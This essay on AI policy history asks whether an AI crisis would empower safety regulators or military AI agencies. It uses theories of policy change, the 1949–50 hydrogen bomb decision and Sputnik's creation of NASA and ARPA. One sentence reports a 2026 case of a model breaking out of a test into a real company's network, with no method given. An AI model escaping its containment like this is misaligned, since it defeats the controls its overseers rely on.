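# Whether an AI Crisis Would Strengthen Safety Institutions or Speed Up Military AI

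## What an AI shock is and which agencies would compete over the response

An AI shock is a sudden event involving artificial intelligence that forces a government to reconsider its policy. It could be an accident, an attack, or news that a rival country has built something alarming. Governments often respond to such events by giving agencies money and new powers. After a serious AI shock, these might go to the regulators and testing institutes that restrain AI, or equally to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which want more AI.

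*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes a scenario for each of these responses. In one, governments build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them in a worldwide halt. In the other, the United States runs a national project, racing to build advanced AI and to establish control over its development everywhere else. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that humans lose control of AI, and the risk of war, as low or moderate at most under the halt and high under the national project. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours the halt, so their ratings are not neutral. But a defence official who favoured the national project could still describe the choice in the same way.

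A warning shot is an event that makes a larger future danger visible without itself being the catastrophe. People who worry about AI often place some hope in one, because it might frighten governments into regulating in time. But it can also make them afraid of someone else's AI, and the usual response to that fear is to seek better AI of their own. No government has yet faced an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so the evidence on which response would prevail is indirect, drawn from the nuclear age, 2001, and the smaller AI alarms of 2023 and 2026.

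### Accidents, attacks and rivals

The kind of shock matters because it affects whom people blame and which remedy they think of first. If an AI system that balances supply on an electricity grid fails and blacks out several states, people will blame the system or the company that built it, and the remedy that comes to mind is inspection. If a hostile group uses AI to cause the same blackout, officials will blame an enemy and think first of defence and retaliation, for which they may well want more AI. A rival can also cause a shock by demonstrating a new ability, even if nobody is harmed. If a foreign state showed that its AI could find a way into almost any computer network, the obvious remedy would be to catch up. The Soviet satellite Sputnik was a shock of this sort in 1957.

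Real events are often hard to label. A model that breaks out of a test and into a real company's network, as happened in 2026, can look like an accident to a safety engineer and like a new weapon to an intelligence officer. In the first days after a blackout, investigators may not know whether it was an attack. Agencies therefore compete partly over what to call the event. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how issues reach governments, describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions have access to it. If defence officials already hold the policy monopoly on AI when a blackout happens, the government will probably treat it as a defence problem.

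### The agencies and the four outcomes

A safety institution is a public body whose job is to test, limit or regulate a dangerous technology. It wants to examine AI systems before their public release and to be able to stop those that fail. The closest US example has been CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. A capability agency is a defence or intelligence agency whose job is to acquire a technology and use it against adversaries. It wants the best AI systems early, with few restrictions on how it uses them. A leading US example is the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

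Whether an agency is civilian or military is a poor guide to whether it would put safety first. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control, and the commission produced the country's nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department's job of promoting American industry can conflict with telling that industry to slow down. On the military side, the NSA defends American networks as well as spying on foreign ones. A military laboratory may also test an AI system for dangerous behaviour as carefully as any regulator would, since soldiers do not want weapons that misfire.

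Whether new money or power counts as a gain for safety or for capability therefore depends on how the agency uses it. This is hard to judge for pre-release testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available. Whoever does the testing may reach the same finding, such as that the model can break into a bank's computer systems. A safety institution would use that finding to delay the model or demand safeguards, while a capability agency could use it to decide which model to buy. Some agencies will do both, and an outsider must then divide the gain between the two purposes or admit that the public record is not detailed enough to do so.

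Either group may gain alone, both may gain, or neither may gain. Safety institutions alone gain if, for example, a legislature passes a licensing law for AI and leaves the defence budget unchanged. Capability agencies alone gain if the money goes to a military AI programme and regulators get only a seat on a committee. Both gain if a government funds inspectors and weapons in the same year, which it may do because it wants to control AI at home while outbuilding a rival abroad. This outcome can hide a large imbalance, since ten million dollars for inspectors and ten billion for the armed forces would count as a gain for both.

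Neither group gains if the government does nothing, or if companies promise to do better and attention moves on. Barnett and Scher describe a similar scenario, Light-Touch, in which private companies carry on with limited government intervention. They doubt that it could last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes militarily and economically important. But this forecast is about the long run, and a single shock could still pass without changing anything.

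### Measuring who gained

Budgets alone are a poor guide to which agency won. The economic historian Robert Higgs, writing for Econlib, an online economics library, distinguishes the size of a government from its scope (how many matters it tries to influence or control) and its power (how effectively it can coerce). These can grow at different speeds. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately expanded the federal government's scope and power, but the system took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. Coyne points out in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* that a single agency can also hold a wide range of powers on a relatively small budget.

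Five measures together give a fairer picture and make one crisis comparable with another:

- Money. This means new funding after inflation, leaving out sums that an agency has merely moved from one of its programmes to another.
- Legal authority, or what the agency may now order, forbid or inspect that it could not before. A power to block the release of a model is worth much more than a power to request a meeting about it.
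- The lead role. Some agency chairs the response, sees the evidence first and has the last word in a dispute. A president can hand this role over in an afternoon, so it can move long before any money does.
- Staff. An institute with forty employees cannot inspect very much, whatever the statute allows.
- How long the gains lasted, once the public had stopped paying attention.

The measures can conflict, and there is no common scale for comparing them. For example, one agency may get the money while another leads the response.

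All five also share a baseline problem. Some of what happens after a shock would have happened anyway, and growth that was already under way is no evidence of the shock's effect. Imagine a testing institute and a military AI office, each with a budget of $100 million in the year of a shock. The institute had been growing by 10 per cent a year and the military office by 30 per cent. Two years later their budgets look like this:

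| | Budget at the shock | Two years later | Expected from earlier growth | Apparent gain | Gain beyond earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | $100m | $150m | $121m | $50m | $29m |
| Military AI office | $100m | $165m | $169m | $65m | −$4m |

The military office's budget grew more than the institute's, but it ended slightly below the level its earlier growth rate predicted. Only the institute's budget exceeded its predicted level. The predictions assume two years of compound growth at each agency's earlier rate, which gives 100 × 1.1² = 121 for the institute and 100 × 1.3² = 169 for the military office. The assumption that earlier growth would have continued is weak for young agencies with only two or three past budgets.

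Legal authority needs a similar check, but one that takes more judgment. If a bill had already passed one chamber and had the votes in the other, a shock a week before the final vote probably contributed little to its passage. But if a bill had been drafted five years before the shock and had not advanced, the shock may still be the reason it passed.

### Why crises move power

John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland in political science, and Higgs in economic history, each tried to explain how a crisis leads to new policy or bigger government. None of their accounts was mainly about two kinds of agency competing over the same crisis, so using them to predict which kind would win partly extends the originals.

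Kingdon published his theory of policy change in 1984, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He built on an earlier "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and participants exist independently and meet in unpredictable ways. As Signé explains, Kingdon saw three streams in a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, experts work up proposals, often for years, with no particular occasion in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. Policy changes during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. A crisis can open a window, and so can "policy entrepreneurs", people inside or outside government who push a favoured solution and wait for their chance.

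In an AI shock, this favours the agency that already has a plan and political allies, even if its plan fits the problem poorly. A defence department with a costed programme could get it adopted after an accident that had nothing to do with defence, and a safety institution with a finished bill could get it passed after an attack. Large technology companies may shape the response before either does. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who describe such companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", active in all three streams at once.

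Attention alone does not get a proposal adopted. Herweg and colleagues, in a 2015 revision that Signé reviews, split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether it passes. An agency that needs only an instruction from the president faces fewer hurdles than one that needs a statute. Some evidence also suggests that Congress responds to some public concerns about AI more than others. Schiff found in 2024 that public attention to AI on social media led congressional attention when the subject was economics, but had no such influence when it was ethics. A disaster might break that pattern.

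A serious objection to Kingdon's account is that it is hard to test, because almost any law that passes after a crisis seems, in hindsight, to have had a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis tried in 2016 to make the framework testable with measurable signs, such as sudden changes in social indicators, the technical feasibility of a proposal, and whether the governing party "owns" the issue. When agencies compete, a simpler test is to date their proposals. The evidence supports Kingdon if the winner's plan existed before the shock and the loser had nothing ready, and counts against him if a ready plan loses to one that officials improvised in two weeks.

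In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These are focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and can make citizens and officials notice a problem at the same time. He found that they do not automatically open policy windows. According to Signé, the effect depends on how clear the causes and harms are, how much public interest already exists, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later review, also stresses that the effects of focusing events vary over time and across policy domains.

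On this view, the agency that gains most is the one whose allies are best organised in the policy area the event falls under. If the public sees an AI failure as a consumer-safety matter, and safety campaigners are numerous and prepared, regulators should do well. If the failure falls under national security, where contractors, former agency staff and congressional committees have worked together for decades, capability agencies start with an advantage. An AI event with an unclear cause might not help any agency.

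The largest test of the simpler idea that disasters bring reform found no support for it. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries that had scored their own disaster policies from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under a United Nations framework. It compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its score for 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered unusually many disasters, or unusually severe ones, by their own historical standards did not improve more than others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Deaths from natural hazards were nearly three times the long-term average in Australia and less than half the long-term average in Canada, yet policy barely changed in either country.

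The study also illustrates the baseline problem. Sixty-three of the 85 countries reported improvement over the period, so a researcher who visited one of the 85 after a flood would probably have found better policy and credited the flood.

It is less clear how much this applies to AI. Governments graded themselves, and Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the grades in detail for only two countries. Floods and storms are also familiar, while a first AI disaster would not be. The average also doesn't rule out large effects in particular countries. Chile and Japan both had disaster deaths far above their own norms, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's changed little. That difference is roughly what one would expect from Birkland's work. The results are much harder to reconcile with the view that a bad enough event will bring about reform by itself.

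In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Higgs described the ratchet effect, in which government powers gained in a crisis tend to shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier size. Coyne divides the process into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate; it expands quickly when a crisis leads citizens to demand that it "do something"; the expansion peaks; part of it is reversed; and normal growth resumes from a higher level than the old path would have reached. In the example of the testing institute, suppose the budget had risen to $180 million in the first year before falling back to $150 million. The ratchet is the $29 million above the old path, not the $80 million spike or the $50 million total increase.

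Emergency powers persist partly for legal reasons. Higgs notes in Econlib that wartime powers settled into statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, and that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. He also emphasizes ideology, since people who have lived with a new power come to regard it as normal. The agency that holds the emergency powers at the height of a crisis will therefore probably keep many of them and start the next crisis in a stronger position. After an attack, that would usually be a capability agency, and the usual example is the surveillance powers of the 2001 Patriot Act. But the ratchet doesn't inherently favor the military. The Great Depression left behind the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

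Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked for the ratchet effect in American federal spending since 1800. There initially appeared to be four ratchets: the Civil War, the two world wars and the Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only two, the First World War and the Depression. Both coincided closely with a major change in the underlying growth of government, so it is difficult to say how much the crises themselves contributed. Higgs argues that trends and crises shape each other, so treating a crisis as a blip on a trend assumes away the question in dispute. He also claims that the ratchet works on government's scope and power, which spending figures capture poorly. Both arguments are fair, but they make his theory rely on legal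 and institutional history, where it is easier to pick examples that fit.

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003) question whether any mechanism drives what they call the "statist ratchet", and whether people's preferences adapt to emergency powers in the way the theory needs. The mechanism matters in practice for rival agencies. A power that has an expiry date, faces a hostile court and lacks a constituency may lapse, while one with a permanent statute, a large staff and contractors in many congressional districts has many people to defend it.

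## How the first Soviet atomic bomb led to the American hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the scientists advising the American government's civilian Atomic Energy Commission recommended against building a hydrogen bomb in response. President Harry Truman rejected their advice three months later. The case is therefore a test of how much civilian control mattered once a rival had caught up.

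### Civilian control before the Soviet test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the army's wartime bomb project to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the President. The Act, as quoted in the National Security Council's *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material and allowed the President to direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. A General Advisory Committee of scientists advised the commissioners, a Military Liaison Committee represented the armed forces, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the programme for Congress.

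The Act made the common defence and security the commission's overriding purpose, so developing and testing bombs came first. The commission ran the laboratories and could therefore slow a weapon's development, but Congress had not given it the job of limiting weapons.

The Atomic Energy Commission was in political trouble before the Soviet test, according to *Atomic Shield*, its official history by Hewlett and Duncan. In March 1949 General Kenneth Nichols told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the armed services should design, produce and hold atomic weapons. In May Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement". The cost of a construction project at the Hanford plutonium works had risen from nearly $9 million to over $20 million, a bottle of uranium had gone missing from a laboratory, and a Communist student had received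 a commission fellowship. The Joint Committee's majority cleared the commission, but the hearings left Lilienthal exhausted and his colleagues cautious. The last session was on 25 August, four days before the Soviet test.

### What the scientists advised

Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, sent Lilienthal a memo on 5 October urging an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "super", and asking for a special session of the General Advisory Committee. A super would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists had made the first calculations in 1942, and the commission's weapons programme already expected a super by about 1958, so Strauss was asking to speed up an existing plan considerably.

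Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the commission to give high priority to studying new plants for fissionable material, and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The members thought that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the super had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Only building and testing one could show whether it would work. If it did, its power would have no inherent limit, because the designers could keep adding cheap deuterium.

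All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed on what the country should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. They thought the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that the super "might become a weapon of genocide". To the argument that the Soviets might build one anyway, they replied that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if the Soviets ever used a super, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on total war by holding back.

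Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, signed a minority annex that used harsher language, calling the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect another power's test, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if someone cheated.

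### The case for building it

The five commissioners passed the question to Truman on 9 November. Their memorandum, which the State Department later published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, records a three-to-two split. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against the super for the time being. Lilienthal argued that it would add nothing to American strength, and that the public already overrated atomic weapons as a cheap way to be secure. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, and to build the weapon if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

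All five commissioners, including those who opposed the super, accepted that the Soviets could probably develop one about as quickly as the United States, and that keeping pace with a determined Soviet effort would require "vigorous action now". They noted that the commission normally took full responsibility for decisions on new weapons, after consulting the Defense Department. But they considered this decision too important to make themselves, and so left it to people who were less likely to agree with the opponents.

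Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, attacked the scientists' reasoning in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He thought they had contradicted themselves. If atomic bombs could do the same job, he argued, the super deserved no special objection, and if it was a new order of weapon, it must matter militarily. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to equal one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles, and he saw no moral difference between the two. He called the Fermi–Rabi proposal a "mere paper pledge", at odds with three years of American insistence on inspection. He estimated that development would cost $200–300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime project.

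The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. The advisers thought that Soviet cities offered few targets large enough to need a super, and that its unlimited power was itself the danger. These views are compatible, because a weapon can add little to one side's defence and still be a catastrophe for everyone. But the advisers had no reassuring account of what it would be like to face a Soviet super without having one.

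The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense in a memorandum of 23 November 1949 that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They added that American restraint would not stop others from developing the weapon, and that military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections. Two days later, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss predicted that the Kremlin would not believe the United States if it renounced the weapon. He warned that if the United States then changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

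### Truman's decision

Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Lilienthal was opposed and Johnson's military advisers were strongly in favour, so Acheson's view was decisive. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who helped Acheson, described the process in the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Arneson and Johnson, 1990). Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, but they did not persuade him. Arneson and his colleagues already believed that "there really wasn't any choice", because the Soviets would certainly build the weapon if the United States held back. George Kennan, the department's best-known expert on the Soviet Union, opposed the super and was not in the group.

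On 31 January 1950 Truman announced, in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, that he had directed the commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". In a letter to Lilienthal the same day (Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files), he also ordered the commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work jointly. This gave the military a formal say over a programme that the commission had previously controlled, a change that the wording of the public statement did not suggest. William Foster, as acting Secretary of Defense, later cited the letter's instruction in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he asked for a new review of the effort.

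Officially, Truman had only approved finding out whether the weapon was feasible. His advisers warned, in a passage that the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the bomb. In early March, before any such test, Truman issued a further secret order for an all-out effort, as The New York Review of Books recounts.

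The advisers probably lost mainly because of fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Everyone who favoured the American weapon relied on that possibility, and the opponents could not rule it out. Secrecy also hurt the advisers. They had asked the government to declassify enough for Truman to explain the issue publicly, but the Joint Chiefs wanted all of it kept at the highest classification. Scientists outside the programme, churches and the press therefore had little chance to organise before the decision. An open debate might not have changed the outcome, though. McMahon also wanted one, and he expected the public to be alarmed at the thought of a Soviet hydrogen bomb in New York harbour.

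Because so few people made the decision, institutional allies mattered more than public opinion. The hydrogen bomb's supporters included the Joint Chiefs and the chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw the commission. The advisers who opposed it had the support of three commissioners, one of them worn out by a summer of hearings. This fits Birkland's view that the organised side gains from a shock. It also fits Kingdon's view that ready plans have an advantage, because the bomb was already in the weapons programme, while the advisers had drafted their proposal to renounce it in a weekend.

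### How much of the build-up the Soviet test explains

American nuclear and military strength grew enormously over the next three years. The official figures, with spending in the dollars of the time, are:

| | Nuclear warheads | Defence spending, fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 50 | $9.1bn |
| 1949 | 170 | $13.2bn |
| 1950 | 299 | $13.7bn |
| 1951 | 438 | $23.6bn |
| 1952 | 841 | $46.1bn |
| 1953 | 1,169 | $52.8bn |

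Little of the increase in spending can be due to the Soviet test alone. Spending rose by only about 4 per cent in the 1950 fiscal year, which ran from July 1949 to June 1950 and included the test and the hydrogen bomb decision but almost none of the Korean War. Budgets take time to change, but Truman's January 1950 request to Congress for the following fiscal year was also close to flat. The large rise came after North Korea invaded the South in late June 1950.

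The effect of *NSC 68* is harder to separate from that of the Korean War. Truman ordered this review of national strategy in the same directive as the hydrogen bomb, so it was partly a product of the Soviet test. *NSC 68* called for a much larger military effort in April 1950 but gave no cost. Truman adopted it only in September, after the war had transformed the politics of defence spending and made the money available. The review probably influenced what the new money bought and how long the increase lasted.

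The espionage of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviets, can explain even less of the January decision, because British police arrested him in early February, after Truman's announcement. His case may well have contributed to the March order. Fuchs had attended a seminar on the superbomb at Los Alamos, and the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy* prints a department memorandum about him, dated 13 February, before the special committee's second report to Truman.

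The Soviet test also cannot explain all the growth in the warhead count. The count more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, before the test could have had much effect, and the commission had already tested improved designs in the Pacific in 1948. New plants take years to build, so some of the warheads of 1953 came from decisions made before August 1949. None of the 1953 warheads were hydrogen bombs in regular service, since the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test was not until November 1952.

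The clearest effects of the Soviet test were the hydrogen bomb and the military's larger role in atomic policy. In 1951 the commission gave the military a major part of the stockpile, a step it had long resisted. By then Dean, who had voted with Strauss, had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman. The commission had far more work than before, almost all of it in making weapons.

### Whether restraint could have worked

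In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the advisers had been basically right. He considered what would have happened if Truman had taken their advice. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true superbomb in 1955, as they did. But the United States would have had a warning in August 1953, when the Soviets tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear device, and could have started its programme then. The real American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. The same interval from August 1953 would have ended in May 1956, only some months after the Soviet test, and the faster computers available by then might have shortened it. Until then the United States would have relied on a large stock of atomic bombs, as the majority annex had proposed.

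Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the example that the majority of the advisers hoped to set would have had no effect in Moscow. But Sakharov's testimony does not count against York's claim that the United States could safely have waited, because York's worst case already assumes that the Soviets went ahead at full speed.

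Arneson, who had spent two years in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, thought the Soviets would never accept an agreement that opened their territory to inspectors. Under the Fermi–Rabi pledge, a ban on testing supers might not have needed inspectors, because the weapon was worthless without a test and the commissioners believed they could detect one from outside the country. McMahon agreed that the blast of a full-sized super would probably be detectable, but he had heard that monitoring instruments would not identify the tritium and deuterium. Washington never offered Moscow the pledge, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have responded. The two governments did agree to ban atmospheric tests in 1963, when both already had hydrogen bombs.

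## How Sputnik produced NASA and ARPA, 1957–58

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on 4 October 1957. Like the atomic test of 1949, it was a Soviet technical success that came sooner than most Americans expected and harmed nobody. Within a year it led to two new American agencies. NASA took over civilian spaceflight, and ARPA, now called DARPA, handled advanced research for the Defense Department. Most supporters of a civilian agency wanted it so that the United States would do better in space. This weakens NASA's standing as the usual example of a military scare that ended in a civilian institution.

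### Eisenhower's attempt to calm the public

The satellite weighed 184 pounds and carried a radio transmitter. The rocket that launched it alarmed people because one that could lift a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower was much less worried, telling reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, part of an official history, calls his failure to appreciate the psychological side of the launch his greatest error in the crisis.

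Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics about Soviet missiles, but he could not publish it without revealing that American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter in a study of his presidency, the photographs showed that the Soviets had made no preparations to deploy long-range missiles. On 3 November the Soviets launched a much heavier Sputnik with a dog aboard. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January to 57 per cent in November, though the Little Rock desegregation crisis and a weak economy also hurt him. In December the *Washington Post* summarised a secret report by the Gaither Committee, an official panel that wanted to spend an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence.

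The public may have been calmer than Congress. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson found that 40 per cent of Americans had dismissed Sputnik without serious thought, and that 80 per cent believed their country was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis, with help from defence contractors and scientists who hoped for research money. If he is right, the pressure on Eisenhower came largely from organised groups, as it had on Truman in 1949.

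On 7 November Eisenhower named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to the new post of special assistant for science and technology. He also moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. The idea of a science adviser came from Isidor Rabi, who had signed the minority annex against the hydrogen bomb. Killian saw the president regularly and sat in on meetings of the cabinet and the National Security Council, whereas in 1949 the scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb had reached Truman only through the Atomic Energy Commission and a cabinet committee.

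Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on satellites and missiles on 25 November and heard 73 witnesses. In January he told his party that whoever won the race for outer space would have "total control over the earth". But later that month his subcommittee issued a 17-point plan that included a new civilian space agency. Although Johnson was Eisenhower's most dangerous critic, he was an ally on who should run space.

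### The rival bids

In the autumn of 1957 no agency was clearly in charge of space, and several thought they should be. The Army employed the most experienced rocket engineers, a team at Huntsville, Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, who had designed Germany's V-2. On the day Sputnik was launched, von Braun was showing Neil McElroy, the incoming Secretary of Defense, around the base, and begged him for permission to put up a satellite in sixty days. McElroy's deputy, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. The government had instead relied on Vanguard, a new rocket that a Navy laboratory was developing separately from the missile programmes. Vanguard exploded on the launch pad on 6 December. Von Braun's team launched Explorer I, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958.

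The Air Force had been responsible for long-range missiles and military satellites since 1950 (Hall 1992, *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*), and it was already working on a reconnaissance satellite. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had experience building bombs, wanted to develop nuclear propulsion and had senators ready to sponsor bills on its behalf. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) was a civilian research body, founded in 1915, with laboratories, wind tunnels and about 8,000 staff. Its leaders thought the organisation's survival depended on space work, and claimed that its original statute already covered such work.

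McElroy, who had just arrived from the soap company Procter & Gamble, could not easily choose between the services, so he proposed a new agency of his own to manage satellites, missile defence and the "vast weapon systems of the future". The services fought the idea hard, according to a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s. They tried to limit the agency to two projects and to strike the words "manage" and "operate" from its charter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in writing. While McElroy was in Europe in December, the Air Force set up a space directorate that would have taken over much of the same work, and he forced it to withdraw the plan. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile development, told a Senate subcommittee that ARPA would be "a very great mistake".

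McElroy won because Eisenhower backed him. The president had long been angry about rivalry between the services, which had left the Army and the Air Force developing almost identical missiles. In his State of the Union message in January 1958, he told the services to stop their disputes, and that month he asked Congress for $10 million for ARPA. But Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that McElroy could create an operating agency without a new law. Congress compromised in February, letting the Secretary of Defense run whatever advanced space projects the president chose, but only for one year.

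ARPA opened on 7 February with temporary charge of nearly all of the American space effort. Its first director, Roy Johnson, a former General Electric executive, expected to run a large military programme. In July he urged McElroy to read a paper, written for him by two technical advisers, that predicted weapons in orbit, satellite interceptors and a base on the moon. By then his position was already weak. Eisenhower had warned in March, when he approved ARPA's first space projects, that a civilian agency might take some of them. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, an April memorandum to Killian reviewed more than $500 million of ARPA's programmes to help decide which should move.

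### Why Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency

It isn't clear when Eisenhower decided on civilian control of the space programme. Finan (2023), in *The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA*, argues that he had decided before the end of 1957 and kept it quiet. But on 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders in Congress that he favoured leaving all space work in the Defense Department, because the country's main interest in space would be military for some years. He may have been exaggerating for that audience. Killian had not settled on one plan either. According to NASA's summary, his memorandum of 30 December 1957 offered two options, expanding NACA or creating a central space laboratory run by the Defense Department. The simplest reading is that Eisenhower leaned towards civilian control early on, but his advisers had to persuade him that it needed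 a separate agency.

Several arguments helped persuade Eisenhower to put the space programme under a civilian agency. Scientists feared that the Pentagon would support only research with a military use and would classify the results. The White House wanted neutral countries, which were impressed by the Soviet launches, to see American spaceflight as peaceful. Eisenhower also did not want to add another large and expensive programme to a Defense Department he already found hard to control.

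Reconnaissance gave Eisenhower a further reason, which he could not discuss in public. In the 1950s no treaty specified how far up a country's airspace extended, so the Soviet Union could have treated a satellite passing overhead as violating its airspace, as it would a spy plane. In 1955 a panel under Killian had proposed that the United States first launch a small scientific satellite. If no government protested, the launch would set a precedent for "freedom of space", and the United States could then send a satellite with a camera on a similar orbit. Hall explains that Eisenhower's advisers wanted space to have a legal status like that of the high seas, which are open to the ships of every country.

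Sputnik passed over many countries and none protested, which set a precedent for reconnaissance satellites. Four days after the launch, Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and the president next asked about reconnaissance satellites. In *Into the Unknown Together*, a history of relations between NASA and the Defense Department, Erickson (2005) concludes that the search for reliable reconnaissance of the Soviet Union was the basic force behind Eisenhower's space policy.

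A civilian agency fitted this policy well, but it is doubtful that legal cover for secret satellites decided the matter in 1958. The agency's open, scientific launches would make satellites over other countries seem normal, and the secret ones could follow under the same legal principle. That precedent already existed, though, and a scientific programme did not need a civilian agency, since a Navy laboratory was running Vanguard. Eisenhower also cited reconnaissance on 4 February as the main reason to leave space with the Defense Department.

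### What the Budget Bureau and the scientists contributed

The science advisers set the new agency's purpose, and the Bureau of the Budget, the president's staff for spending and government organisation, designed its structure. In December Killian asked the Bureau to plan the space programme's administration, and the job went to William Finan, an assistant director. The Finan who wrote the 2023 study is his son, which is a reason for some caution about the credit he gives the Bureau. However, he supports his account with successive drafts of the bill and Killian's praise for the Bureau's help.

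In early February the Bureau compared four options:

- The Defense Department could keep everything. The planners thought that its resources were already stretched and that civilian space projects had little to do with its central mission.
- The Atomic Energy Commission could take over. It was mainly concerned with one form of energy, and the planners expected spacecraft to use chemical fuel.
- Congress could create a Department of Science and Technology, as Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed. This would take too long.
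- NACA could become the core of a new agency. The Bureau and the science advisers both chose this.

Killian and the Bureau of the Budget disagreed about who should run the new agency. A committee of scientists and engineers governed NACA and appointed its director, and at first Killian and most of his colleagues wanted to keep that arrangement. The Bureau insisted on a single head, appointed by the president and answerable to him. Its planners thought that a committee would be too slow and that its members had no experience of running anything so expensive and political. Killian came to agree. On 5 March Eisenhower approved the plan and added that committees had "failed badly" to control activities and money.

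The White House then kept the Defense Department out of the drafting, because it expected the military to delay the bill or demand drastic changes. The Pentagon and nine other agencies received the text on 26 March and had until noon on the 31st to comment. Quarles asked for NASA to have the same relationship with the Defense Department as NACA, which would have made NASA a helper on military projects. The Bureau refused. With more time, the services might well have won, since they had the engineers, the launch sites and powerful allies in Congress.

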